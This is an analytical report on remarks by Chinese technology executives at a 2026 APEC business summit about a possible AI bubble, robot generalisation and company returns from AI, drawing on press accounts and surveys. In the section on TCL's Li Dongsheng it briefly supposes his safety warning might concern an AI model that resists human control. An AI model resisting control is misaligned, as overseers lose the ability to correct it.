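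Some of those buyers could be elsewhere in APEC. According to China Newsweek, Japan and South Korea want factory robots because their populations are ageing, while Vietnam and Indonesia are more cautious because they worry about losing factory jobs. Chinese robot makers also rely on other Asia-Pacific economies for some high-end sensors, precision transmission parts and computing chips. Lei told the summit that the region's supply chains complement each other, and that companies would work together more easily if they understood and trusted one another more.

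## Are the models good enough yet?

Robin Zeng of CATL asked Robin Li whether the models were good enough yet at the morning business dialogue, just after Li argued that applications were important. Li answered that AI was very good at solving problems but not at posing them or checking the results, according to Phoenix TV.

The speakers disagreed most about whether the models were good enough. At the AI panel, Li said that large models were already very capable and that companies had to catch up with them. On the same stage, Wang Xingxing of Unitree said the models that control robots still lacked the ability he needed most. In the afternoon, Li Dongsheng of TCL described a contest in which six engineers with a large model had tied with a team of 30 engineers.

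### Li's answer to Zeng

The exchange was a single question with a fairly modest answer, though Phoenix TV billed it as a clash. The Beijing News reports that Li also suggested the two companies could work together on batteries for AI computing.

The Beijing News printed a more positive version of the answer, in which Li said that AI was getting better at improving itself in scientific fields and would work extremely hard on a solution if someone told it clearly what problem to solve. This version leaves out the weaknesses, though it implies one of them, that a person still has to define the problem. Li was probably speaking English, so both outlets may have translated his words as well as shortened them.

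The two weaknesses matter because people have to do the work that the model can't. Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to write a market report. With AI, she spends 10 minutes explaining what she wants and 20 minutes checking the draft. If one draft in four is so poor that she has to write the report herself, the average rises from 30 minutes to 45. If checking also takes 40 minutes instead of 20, the average is 65 minutes, which is longer than she would need without AI.

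Li's answer is probably too broad, because checking is much easier in some fields than in others. A programmer can run tests on new code, and software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. A company that asks AI for a pricing strategy may have to wait a year to find out whether the advice was good.

### Why it matters for a bubble

If today's models are good enough, the way customers use AI is keeping them from earning more. Li took roughly this view on the panel, where he told companies to reorganise. If that view is right, spending more on training better models won't solve the problem, and much of the money could be wasted.

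If the models aren't good enough yet, more spending on them may still pay off, even though customers have gained little from AI so far. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process an insurance claim and gets each step right 98% of the time. It will make a mistake on about 33 of every 100 claims. If a better model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, that number falls to about 10. A small improvement in the model could therefore turn a product that loses the insurer money into one that saves it money.

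Li also said that combining AI, agents and data immediately improved efficiency and results in almost every setting, according to The Paper. If so, it is odd that most companies have not increased their earnings by using AI. Besides the lack of reorganisation, one possible reason is that the improvements are real but cost more than they are worth, especially when staff time spent checking AI output is included.

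Models can also be capable enough but too expensive. The day before the panels, Alibaba released its Qwen4 model, which cut the average cost of a task by 60%, according to a headline on the Chinese portal 中华网. If the manufacturer in the earlier example saved 60% on its whole AI bill of 10 million yuan, its annual loss of 4 million yuan on AI would become a gain of 2 million. But the seller would lose 6 million yuan of revenue unless the manufacturer used much more AI. Cheaper models can therefore solve the customers' problem and leave investors in AI companies worse off.

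### TCL's contest between engineers and AI

Li Dongsheng said that TCL had recently held an internal product design contest between 30 engineers and six engineers using a large model. The smaller team was more efficient in the first round, and the second round, held the week before the summit, was a draw.

中华网's *李东生在2026年APEC谈AI落地* (2026) reads like publicity for TCL, but it reports that the team with the model did worse on quality than the 30 engineers in the first round. The Beijing News left this out. 凤凰网's *TCL董事长李东生：AI累计创造约25亿元综合效益* (2026) also mentions the quality problem, but it omits the team sizes and misleadingly describes the contest as AI against engineers. Six engineers worked with the AI, and they could define the problem and check the results, the two things that Robin Li had told Zeng AI does badly. The contest is therefore weak evidence of what the model could have done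 alone.

None of the three accounts names the product or explains how TCL measured efficiency and quality. If efficiency means output per engineer, the smaller team started with a fivefold advantage, because if both teams finished in ten days, the larger would have used 300 engineer-days and the smaller 60. If efficiency means the time to a finished design, the smaller team's lead is much more impressive. The accounts also don't mention who judged the designs or whether the judges knew which team had made them.

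The draw is also ambiguous. The team with the model may have caught up on quality and kept its lead in efficiency, or it may have slowed down because it took more care. TCL may have used a better model in the second round, but the engineers also had more practice by then, and the task may have been easier.

Six engineers with the model matched a team of 30, but the model probably made each engineer less than five times as productive. Thirty people working on one design spend a lot of time coordinating, so they rarely finish five times as fast as six. TCL would have needed a third team, of six engineers without the model, to measure the model's contribution. If that team had taken twice as long as the 30, the model would have doubled the speed of the six engineers, which is still a big effect.

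Li Dongsheng, who also warned about the direction of AI, was confident about its abilities. The Beijing News quotes him as saying that after a third and fourth round of improvements the model would "certainly" be smarter than people, though people would still be very important. 中华网 quotes him more mildly, as saying that AI keeps getting stronger but human experience and creativity remain irreplaceable. He may well be right about the trend, but two rounds of one company's contest are weak evidence that the model will certainly become smarter than people.

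TCL is already using AI in product design. On 13 November its display subsidiary, TCL CSOT (TCL华星), put what it calls a "silicon-based employee" to work, according to 东方财富网's *TCL华星硅基员工昨日正式上岗* (2026). The system combines a large model, several agents and engineering software, and it covers the whole design process from planning to simulation and testing. The article reports that it makes responses to customers' requests 80% faster. The system had been in official use for only four days when Li Dongsheng spoke, so it had little time to build a track record. It is unclear from the accounts whether it was the model in the contest.

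### AI on TCL's production lines

TCL has more experience with AI in its display factories, where it started using it about five years ago. 中华网 reports results the company published earlier. The accuracy of automatic defect classification rose from 85% to 95%, and a visual inspection system cut the rate of missed defects by 85%. The time needed to draw up a production schedule fell from seven days to 30 minutes.

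If the accuracy figures are right, the factory now misclassifies 500 out of every 10,000 defects instead of 1,500. AI does this paid work well enough for TCL to rely on it. The work suits AI unusually well because engineers can define each type of defect in advance, inspectors can check a sample of the answers, and the same task comes up thousands of times a day.

These results fit Robin Li's answer to Zeng, because TCL's staff pose the problem and can check the solution. They are weaker evidence about large models, because factories were using AI to inspect products before large models existed, and 中华网 credits the faster scheduling to better algorithms. In the design contest, which is closer to the open-ended office work companies now buy tokens for, the team with the model was faster at first but produced worse designs.

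### One robot for any home

Wang Xingxing called AI in 2026 "most exciting" because, he said, the public sees only part of its progress, and breakthroughs out of public view were coming much faster. 甬派's *人形机器人已经临近技术突破临界点* (2026), an article from a news service in his home city of Ningbo, reports that he meant both large models and embodied AI. He felt he should spend more time using AI every day.

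But Wang also said that a major obstacle for robots was generalisation, a model's ability to work in settings it was not trained on. According to Yicai, he wants one model and one robot that can start work in any home immediately, without retraining. In HKCNA's clip, he calls this the thorniest problem of the moment.

The success of language models in offices and daily life has raised expectations for robots, Wang said, according to Phoenix's technology desk. But robots have a harder job because the rooms, objects and tasks around them keep changing. A robot that has learned to clear china cups from one kitchen table may find glass ones in the next home, along with a deeper sink and a dog in the way. Robots also have less training data. The internet contains a vast amount of text but no similar record of how hard to grip a wet glass, so people often have to produce the data by controlling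 robots remotely.

Wang thought worldwide progress in 2026 had brought a breakthrough within sight, and that it might come quickly. The accounts don't mention which results he had in mind, and some make his timing sound firmer than it was. 甬派 presents a breakthrough in 2027 as part of a "key prediction", but in Phoenix TV's direct quotation Wang says "if", and he was asking what the industry would have to do in that case. It would therefore be unfair to call him wrong if 2027 passes without one. His company, whose shares started trading in Shanghai in August, benefits when people believe a breakthrough is close.

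### How well do robots generalise?

Xiaomi's apartment demonstration suggests that Wang is right about the obstacle, because it used several hundred hours of extra training data, and he wants to make that kind of preparation unnecessary.

If each new home needed 300 hours of data from a person controlling the robot, at 50 yuan an hour, that would add 15,000 yuan to the price of every robot. Collecting the data for a million homes would take 300 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150,000 people. A robot that needs this much preparation could be a good product for a few wealthy customers, but not for the mass market.

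Factories need much less generalisation. A station on a production line may run for 4,800 hours a year with the same parts in the same places, so 300 hours of preparation is reasonable. The remaining problem is reliability. Judging by Xiaomi's success rates in July, today's models may be nearly good enough for some factory jobs, but they are still far from good enough for homes.

A convincing test of Wang's goal would be to put a robot in, say, 50 unfamiliar homes, give it the same list of chores in each, and count how many it finished without help or extra training. Neither Wang's remarks nor Xiaomi's demonstration included such a result.

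On the day of the panel, Caixin reported that the chip designer AMD was buying World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion. World Labs develops models that represent three-dimensional spaces, which could help robots cope with unfamiliar rooms. The price reflects AMD's hopes and isn't evidence of what robots can do.

Yicai concluded that Wang and Robin Li did not contradict each other, which seems right. Li was mostly talking about models that work with text and data in companies, and Wang about models that have to move a machine around a kitchen. An investor could accept both views and conclude that better models are worth paying for in robotics but would make less difference in offices.

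### What would come after a breakthrough

Wang expected a breakthrough in generalisation to bring new problems. He said Unitree might make a few tens of thousands of robots a year now, and asked what would happen if it suddenly had to make millions or even tens of millions. The current figure probably includes four-legged robots, which Unitree sold before it moved into humanoids. Even if Unitree doubled its output every year, it would need nearly seven years, until about 2033, to go from 30,000 robots a year to 3 million.

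Reliability and repairs become harder as the number of robots grows. If each robot breaks down once every two years, a company with 30,000 robots in use must make about 41 repairs a day. With 3 million, it must make about 4,100, many of them in people's homes. It would need technicians and spare parts in hundreds of cities, and the cost could easily use up the profit on a cheap robot.

Wang listed safety as another challenge. If 3 million robots each do 50 chores a day, and one chore in a million goes dangerously wrong, there will be 150 dangerous incidents a day. Xiaomi had safety staff standing by during its factory trial, but a family won't have them at home. A model that can do the housework could therefore still be too unsafe to sell.

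According to Yicai, Wang said China was strong in manufacturing but weaker in the most advanced AI models, computing power and talent, and called for more cooperation between countries. If he is right, Chinese companies are better prepared to produce millions of robots than to make the breakthrough that would create demand for them.

He also thought that robots might need far more computing power than almost anyone imagines, Yicai reported in a news flash from the panel. He gave no figure, but heavy use is likely because a robot has to interpret what its cameras see and adjust its movements many times a second for as long as it works, while an office worker may ask a chatbot only a few questions an hour. Some of this computing has to happen on a chip inside the robot, because a machine carrying a hot pan can't wait for a slow connection. Training the models would still require data centres.

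Demand from robots could therefore make a bubble less likely. If companies cancel the tokens they have bought for their staff, robot developers could rent some of the spare computing power. But they would have to need it soon, because if robots don't reach millions of homes until 2033, most of the chips that data centres bought in 2026 will be out of date by then.

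## How many of them warned of a bubble, and how do their views compare?

In the press reports of the summit, only one Chinese technology executive, Robin Li, warned of an AI bubble. Lei Jun described the same gap between spending and returns without using the word "bubble". Li Dongsheng of TCL and Fang Rong of ZTE warned instead about who controls AI and whether it is safe.

### The count

Reports from 17 November name at least ten heads of Chinese technology and manufacturing companies among the speakers: Robin Li, Lei Jun, Wang Xingxing, Li Dongsheng, Fang Rong, Robin Zeng, Wang Chuanfu, Dong Mingzhu, Zhou Jian and Han Bicheng. One of the ten mentioned a bubble, and two said few companies were earning much from AI.

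Most of the others talked about their own industries. Xinhua's round-up of the day, *共绘新图景 共话新机遇* (2026), quotes Zeng on swapping a car's battery in 99 seconds, Wang Chuanfu on the 19 million new-energy vehicles BYD has built, and Han on artificial limbs that people control with their nerves. The Beijing News reported that Dong used her panel to offer Gree's components to Zhou, whom she had just met.

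Most of the other eight were on panels about subjects other than AI, and the reports don't mention anyone asking them about a bubble, so the low count doesn't mean that they disagreed with Robin Li.

Political leaders spoke on the second day. Xinhua's *聚焦APEC｜多位领导人在APEC工商领导人峰会上呼吁开放创新合作* (2026) covers seven of them, including Vladimir Putin, South Korea's Lee Jae-myung and Canada's Mark Carney. Lee wanted the region to make full use of the AI revolution, and Australia's Anthony Albanese mentioned AI's risks as well as its opportunities. The article names no Chinese technology executives and doesn't mention a bubble.

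Reporters quote only a few sentences from each speaker, so another executive may have mentioned a bubble in passing. It is less likely that a strong warning from a famous executive went unreported, because AI shares had been falling for days and it would have made an easy headline.

Lei is the hardest speaker to classify, and a reader could reasonably count his remarks as a second warning. But because he expected the returns to come, it seems fairer to say he shared Li's concern without drawing Li's conclusion.

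Liao Lin, chairman of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, came closest to a third warning. He said the bank had to manage the relationship between "iteration and investment cycles" as it adopted AI, according to the Beijing News. He probably meant that a system can become outdated before it has paid for itself. For example, a system that cost 500 million yuan would have to earn 100 million a year if the bank used it for five years, but 250 million a year if the bank had to replace it after two.

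Liao was talking about his own bank's projects, and he didn't sound as if he expected a crash. He offered to provide "patient capital", meaning money from investors willing to wait for returns, according to Xinhua's report on the AI panel. Gu Shu, who chairs the Agricultural Bank of China, told the digital economy panel that demand for funds would keep growing and that his bank would improve its loan procedures for digital companies, according to Xinhua's *APEC CEO 서밋, 오픈소스 AI·국경 간 결제 등 디지털 경제 협력 모색* (2026).

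### Li Dongsheng on monopoly and loss of control

Li Dongsheng warned about monopoly and safety, not a bubble. 21世纪经济报道's *TCL创始人李东生敲警钟：AI发展不要“走火入魔”* (2026) introduced his remarks as two pieces of "cold thinking" for a red-hot industry, which sounds like advice to investors and is easy to mistake for a warning about a bubble.

The fullest version of Li Dongsheng's remarks is a Caixin news flash, carried in 新浪财经's *TCL李东生：警惕AI技术垄断 防范技术失控* (2026). Li thought AI should be an open technology that benefits everyone, and he called the idea that the winner in AI takes all "rather dangerous". He attributed that idea to a few companies and certain countries that wanted to monopolise the technology and keep others out. He doesn't name a country in this account, but he very likely meant the United States, since that morning's news was about new American limits on GPU exports.

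Believing that the winner takes all can also help cause a bubble. Suppose five companies are competing for a market worth 300 billion yuan to the winner and nothing to the rest. Each has to spend 100 billion to compete. If every company thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it expects an average return of 120 billion on its 100 billion, so all five go ahead. Together they spend 500 billion on a prize worth 300 billion. Li Dongsheng made a different objection, which was that other companies and countries would lose access to AI.

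His second warning was that AI development must not 走火入魔 (*zou huo ru mo*). The phrase comes from stories about martial arts and meditation, in which someone who practises the wrong way loses control and injures himself. In everyday Chinese it often means being obsessed with something, so anyone who saw only the headline could think he was warning about a craze for AI, and perhaps about the money going into it.

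Li Dongsheng warned about AI safety, not a bubble. He called on countries and companies to work together to stop AI from getting out of control and harming people, according to 雷 (2026) in *TCL李东生：AI技术发展不能“走火入魔”*, a report for 封面新闻. The accounts don't explain what kind of accident he feared or which rules he wanted, so he could have meant anything from a badly supervised factory system to a model that resists human control.

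### Fang Rong on sovereignty, security and energy

Fang Rong summed up her view as "digital sovereignty", "secure governance" and "inclusive development", the Beijing News reported. Digital sovereignty is an economy's control over its own data and digital systems. Fang said all the region's economies cared about it, so a foreign company had to follow local rules and show respect before it could expect cooperation.

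Fang gave the example of Indonesia, where ZTE and local partners have set up a hybrid cloud. A business using a hybrid cloud keeps some of its data on its own machines or in a private data centre and rents the rest of its computing from a shared data centre. Fang said the system gave small traders a cheap way to use cloud services. She also said ZTE's training centres had provided about 850,000 instances of training, a total that counts people once for each course they took.

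Fang also spoke about the energy that data centres and networks use, and said ZTE's technology saves telecoms operators worldwide more than 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year (王, 2026, *中兴通讯董事长方榕：帮助全球运营商每年节电超100亿度*). One large nuclear reactor produces roughly that much in a year. The article doesn't give the baseline for the saving, which could look much larger against ten-year-old equipment than against a competitor's latest model.

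None of this was about whether AI earns enough. Digital sovereignty could still make overbuilding more likely, because if the rules keep data within each economy, an idle data centre in one can't take work from a busy one in another. Each economy then has to build enough for its own peak demand. Fang, whose company helps to build the data centres, didn't mention this risk.

### The four main views

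| Speaker | Problem | Cause | Remedy | When it may be solved | Mentioned a bubble? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Li (Baidu) | Most companies using AI don't earn noticeably more | Too few suitable uses, and companies that keep their old way of working | Find better uses and reorganise around AI | No date, but he called it the most urgent task | Yes, as something that might happen |
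| Lei Jun (Xiaomi) | Spending is huge and few companies make money from AI | Very few settings where AI can do useful work | Put AI into phones, cars, factories and robots | A breakthrough in three or four years | No |
| Wang Xingxing (Unitree) | Robots need retraining for each new setting | Models that generalise poorly | Better models, with more cooperation between countries | Perhaps soon, no firm date | No |
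| Li Dongsheng (TCL) | A few companies or countries may monopolise AI, and it may get out of control | "Winner takes all" thinking and weak management of AI | Open technology and joint international controls | No date | No |

The table separates the causes more neatly than the executives did on stage. Lei, for example, said that AI had few workable uses and that companies made little money from it, but he didn't say how much the first explained the second.

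### Where they disagreed

Robin Li and Lei disagreed about how many good uses AI already has. The Paper reported that Li thought AI improved results in almost every setting, while Xinhua's report said "many" settings. A few hours later, Lei called the workable settings "very limited".

They may have been using different standards. If a hotel chain uses AI to answer guests' emails, its staff save time, and Li could call that an improvement. Lei was asking whether companies make money, so he wouldn't count the system if it cost more than the staff time it saved was worth. But they still disagree about what has to change. Li's view implies that the uses already exist and customers have to change how they work, while Lei's implies that someone still has to invent the products. If Lei is right, a company that reorganises today may be doing so around tools that aren't good enough.

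Their timetables are also mismatched. Lei can wait until about 2030 for a great AI phone or robot, but many customers set their AI budgets every year. A company that has gained nothing from AI by the end of 2027 may cancel its AI spending long before Lei's products arrive. Lei could therefore be right about the products, and the bubble Li warned about could still happen.

Robin Li's view in 2023 that the world needs only a few large models also conflicts with Li Dongsheng's fear of monopoly, though nobody seems to have mentioned this on stage. If ten developers each spend 10 billion yuan on similar models, cutting the number of developers to two saves 80 billion yuan, but it also leaves every customer dependent on two suppliers, which is close to what Li Dongsheng wanted to prevent.

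Developers publish open-source models for others to use and adapt. Other companies can build on them without paying to train their own, and no single supplier can cut everyone off, but the developer has a harder time earning back the cost of training. In July, APEC's digital and AI ministers put open source on their agenda for the first time, according to Xinhua. Li Dongsheng wanted AI to be "open", but it is unclear from the accounts whether he meant published models or just fewer restrictions.

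The other differences, including the one between Wang and Robin Li over the models, are mostly about emphasis. Robin Li wanted governments to use policy to reduce AI's risks without holding it back, while Li Dongsheng put more weight on control. But Li Dongsheng is also expanding AI inside TCL, so he is unlikely to have wanted it to stop.

All four called for cooperation, but they wanted different things from it. In Xinhua's round-up, Wang wanted help with computing power and less concern about market share, Lei talked about the region's supply chains and consumers, and Robin Li wanted partners so that each company could concentrate on its main business. Li Dongsheng wanted common controls on AI and an end to technology blockades. Speakers at an APEC event rarely argue against cooperation, so we can infer little from the fact that all four called for it.

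### How the press told the story

Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, put Robin Li's warning in its headline, as did AFP and TechNode. The emphasis on the warning was not limited to foreign media. The host city's own broadcaster, 深视新闻, also put it in a headline, *李彦宏：如果企业用了AI但利润却没涨 AI泡沫就有可能成真* (2026). The headline means that the AI bubble might become real if companies use AI but their profits don't rise, which is a fair summary of what Li said.

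The schedule partly explains why the early stories were about Li alone. TechNode posted its article at 2:27 pm Shenzhen time, and an Indian newspaper posted AFP's at 2:55 pm. Lei arrived at the venue at about 2:30, so neither outlet had much chance to include him. A reporter writing that evening could have said that two executives were worried about returns.

AFP reasonably set the warning beside Nvidia's results on a day when investors were nervous, but this could make readers think Li was talking about share prices.

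Xinhua's coverage focused on cooperation and gave the warning little or no space. Its report on the AI panel, under a headline about how the region can make the AI "cake" bigger together, mentions the bubble in half a sentence, as something to avoid by finding the right applications. The round-up quotes Li only on partnerships. The Korean-language article quotes Lei on AI's "huge opportunity" for the region but omits his remark, from the same panel, that few companies make money from AI.

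Despite its headline, China Daily's *Closer cooperation to unlock AI's potential* (2026) covers Li's warning in some detail, including the rising spending and the missing profits. Managers from FedEx, Agilent, Alstom and the clothing company VF also appear in the article, but only Li mentions a bubble. FedEx's China president, Poh-Yian Koh, wanted AI to bring "tangible improvements in business performance", which is close to Li's advice.

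Yicai Global presented Li and Wang as a contrast between urgency and excitement. The panel's format encouraged this, because each guest began by choosing a superlative, and different choices make guests look divided. Mastercard's chief executive chose "most creative", according to Xinhua, but Yicai Global left him out. The body of its article is more balanced than the headline and gives both men's reasons.

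*APEC李彦宏王兴兴雷军同台谈AI* (2026), from the Zhejiang broadcaster's news service 中国蓝新闻, drew the contrast more sharply. It compared Li, Wang and Lei to chess players with different strategies and described Lei as full of expectation, without mentioning his comments about anxiety. Its headline also placed the three on the same stage, although Lei spoke on a different panel from the other two.

### Did they agree that the technology race was over?

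HKCNA went further and concluded that business leaders were coming to agree that AI was moving from a "technology race" to practical applications and the physical world. It supported this with clips of Lei, Wang, Robin Li and Han Bicheng.

Li's clip fits best, because he says he cares more about getting AI into countries, companies and organisations. Lei's fits the part about the physical world, because he talks about factories and robots. But he also says there that AI has very few workable uses, so he seems to be waiting for the move to applications.

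In his clip, by contrast, Wang hopes for a breakthrough in the models themselves, so the technology race is still on, at least for robots. Han describes a man who took 25,000 steps on his first day with a bionic leg after 20 years without the use of both legs, and asks companies to design for the people who most need a technology, even if they can't pay the most. His argument about who should benefit is moving, but it has little to do with whether the industry is changing direction.

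The quotations therefore support only the claim that Li and Lei wanted more practical uses for AI. Developers still seemed to be competing on models, as Alibaba and Baidu had released new ones in the days before the summit.

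## Is it true that most companies earn no more from AI?

Most companies probably earn no more from AI, although the best evidence comes from outside China. In three large surveys published in 2026, most respondents did not report that their companies had gained from AI. The share who did ranged from at most 11% in one survey to 44% in another. This doesn't have to end in a bubble, because a few large customers can account for most of the spending, and companies may keep paying for AI that doesn't raise their profits.

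### What managers report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful of the three surveys. The researchers worked with central banks and a university, which verified that respondents were executives. This check matters because paid online surveys of executives often attract impostors.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC asked chief executives about revenue and costs. Its *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) gives the share who saw both improve, and TechSpot's *AI hype meets reality* reports how many saw neither improve. The consultancy McKinsey asked employees at all levels about earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), which is roughly operating profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and the answers came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows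 Industry Value, Not Hype*.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, November 2025 to January 2026 | How has AI affected sales per employee over the past three years? | 89% saw no effect, and the average gain was 0.29% |
| PwC | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, published January 2026 | Has AI raised revenue or cut costs? | 56% saw neither, 12% saw both |
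| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May and June 2026 | Has AI added to operating profit? | 37% said it had |

About 31% of the companies in the four-country survey don't use AI, so the 89% figure overstates the share of AI users that saw no effect. If none of the non-users reported an effect, the 11% of companies that did make up 16% of AI users, which still leaves 84% of users reporting no effect. The answer options were also coarse. Any gain below 5% counted as "small", so an executive whose company had gained half a percent could easily have answered that there was no effect.

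PwC's result is closer to an even split. 56% of the chief executives saw neither benefit and 12% saw both, so the other 32% must have seen one, which means 44% saw at least one. But a chief executive has to guess how much of a year's extra revenue came from AI and how much from, say, a new product.

McKinsey's respondents had to make an even harder guess. Of those who use AI in their own work, 28% were middle managers or employees without a management role, and many of them probably don't know what affects their company's operating profit. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, but that would give it a reason to exaggerate the returns.

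The McKinsey survey most closely matches Robin Li's complaint because it repeats a question from 2025. The share of AI-using organisations that were expanding the technology across the whole company rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share of respondents reporting a gain in profit hardly changed. The share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant stayed at about 6%.

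This evidence doesn't settle the question for China, because Yotzov and colleagues questioned no Chinese companies, and the main PwC and McKinsey figures pool answers from nearly a hundred countries. Returns could well be lower where wages are lower. If AI saves an employee five hours a month, that is worth 1,500 yuan to a company paying 300 yuan an hour but only 300 yuan to one paying 60. The second company would need a much cheaper model for the savings to exceed its cost.

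The Chinese technology commentator Nice科技AI (2026) joked in *李彦宏APEC谈AI泡沫 称AI价值在应用层* that Li had overlooked layoffs, which AI had increased even if it hadn't increased profits. Layoffs also appear to be uncommon so far. More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey saw no effect on employment, and 14% of McKinsey's respondents at companies using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce.

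Executives expect AI to do much more over the next three years, raising productivity by an average of 1.4%. They have a good record of forecasting their own sales, but AI may be harder to predict. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, more than twice the share who later reported that it had.

### The MIT report on failed pilots

The best-known figure on this subject, that 95% of AI pilots fail, is also one of the weakest. A pilot is a small trial a company runs before deciding whether to use a product widely. Many newspapers used the figure to sum up an August 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what the research found.

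Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that the 95% figure appears in one sentence with no explanation of its source. The report drew on 52 interviews but disclosed little about the interviewees. Raynovich also quoted Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who could find only a narrower figure in the text, that 5% of custom AI tools had been "successfully implemented". This meant a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool with a small positive return would have counted among the other 95%.

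Even the 5% is ambiguous. In the report's chart, about 20% of organisations had piloted a tool made for a particular task, and 5% had implemented one successfully. If both figures are shares of all the organisations, the failure rate for pilots was 75%. The chart also shows successful use of general-purpose models at 40%, a figure the headlines left out.

NANDA develops technical standards for AI agents, so it had an interest in showing that existing tools fall short. Raynovich's counter-evidence comes from his research firm's database of more than 130 companies that reported gains from AI, and he acknowledges that the firm was looking for successes. The cases show that some large companies believe they benefit, but not how common that is.

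*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, 2025), Wharton's own survey, had much more positive results. Among businesses that measure the return on their generative AI, 74% already had a positive one. Wharton counted a wider range of benefits than NANDA, including individual productivity and employee retention. Companies that measure returns are also likely to manage their AI better than others, so the 74% probably doesn't apply to companies in general.

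In October 2026, the research company Gartner reported that just 3% of organisations said they had met their goals for productivity and savings from AI (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*). This is a poor measure of returns, because a company that hoped to cut its costs by 30% but cut them by 10% may still have made a good profit on the AI.

### What company records show

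Economists can avoid some of these problems by matching companies' use of AI with their accounts. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists a study of EU and US companies from 2019 to 2024. The study found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with the gains concentrated in large companies.

That doesn't mean profits rose by 4%. The gain came through "capital deepening", meaning each worker had more equipment and software. If a worker's yearly output rises from 500,000 yuan to 520,000, but the extra equipment costs 15,000 a year, only 5,000 yuan of the increase is left for wages and profit.

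The 4% gain is also hard to reconcile with what executives reported. If the 69% of companies that use AI had each gained 4%, the average across all companies would be about 2.8%, nearly ten times the executives' figure. Executives may fail to notice gains that build up slowly, and the two studies cover different years and different mixes of companies.

Another possible reason is that AI adopters were already doing better. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive companies are more likely to use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the account records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organisations. Among US public companies, the larger, more valuable ones that spend heavily on research were the most likely to adopt it. An economist who simply compares adopters with other companies will credit AI with strengths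 the adopters already had.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of the largest listed US companies, found no clear financial advantage for those that had gone further with AI. They did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. According to the paper, low productivity outside the technology sector could be a reason companies try AI rather than a result of using it. Revenue per employee can also miss a benefit of AI, because a company can cut its costs without selling more.

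### Gains in programming and other tasks

The evidence of gains is much better for individual tasks. *From the firm- to the application-level* covers a study by Chen and Stratton (2026), who used records of 200 million work events from companies around the world to examine what changed when a company adopted the programming assistants GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Programmers produced moderately more code and completed more tasks, and the quality did not fall. Earlier studies found large gains among customer-support staff at a software company and, in a randomised experiment, among people writing with ChatGPT.

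A gain in one task is smaller when measured across a whole company. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are programmers and AI lets each of them do 20% more, the company has gained the equivalent of 20 people, or 2% of its workforce. It then has to pay for the AI and find profitable work to fill the programmers' extra time.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, found that generative AI's effects were modest in labour surveys and official records compared with those in experiments. It suggests that companies need time to reorganise and make other investments, which is close to Li's explanation. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, more than twice the share who reported a gain in their company's profit.

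Many of the gains inside companies are also small. Among respondents whose companies use AI in supply chain management, 41% reported lower costs there, but most of them put the saving at 10% or less.

Some savings also come at another company's expense. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. The software company loses a sale, so companies as a whole gain less than the organisation saves.

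### How sellers can grow while customers gain little

A seller of AI earns money when customers use its product, whether or not those customers profit from it. Chatterji and colleagues found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise had grown rapidly because new organisations had signed up and existing customers were using it more. Baidu's revenue from AI cloud infrastructure grew by 94% in the quarter to 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026). Falling prices haven't stopped this growth. Michael Chui of McKinsey said the cost per token had fallen but the number of tokens had increased even faster.

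Surveys count every company equally, but a seller's income depends on how much each company spends. For example, a seller might have 100 customers, of which six spend 50 million yuan each and profit from it, while the other 94 spend 1 million each and gain nothing. A survey would find that 94% of customers get no return, but the other six provide 76% of the seller's revenue. If the 94 cancelled, the seller would lose about a quarter of its income, a serious loss but one it might survive.

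Real spending is probably less lopsided, but it leans in this direction. The most successful AI users in McKinsey's survey were more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. So even if most companies earn no more from AI, most of the money may not be wasted. To judge the risk of a bubble, we would need to know how much of the spending comes from customers who profit from AI, and none of these surveys measured that.

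Competition can also keep profits flat at companies that use AI, even when it works well. Suppose ten translation agencies use AI to cut the cost of a page from 100 yuan to 70, including the cost of tokens. If they then compete by cutting their prices by 30 yuan, none earns more per page, and their clients get the savings. But an agency that gave up AI would lose money on every page, so they all keep paying for it.

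Li's test would give a false alarm in a case like this, because the agencies would be reliable customers for years without earning any more. The more worrying customers are those that could cancel tomorrow without being worse off, such as a company whose staff barely use the tokens it buys for them.

### How long factories took to gain from electricity

Li's comparison of AI with electric motors resembles one that the economist Paul David made famous in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". The paper compared computers with dynamos, or electric generators, to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity as much as people expected.

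The delay lasted decades. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but two decades later electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to figures from the paper cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article written after David's death. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

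David and Wright measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, in American manufacturing. It grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

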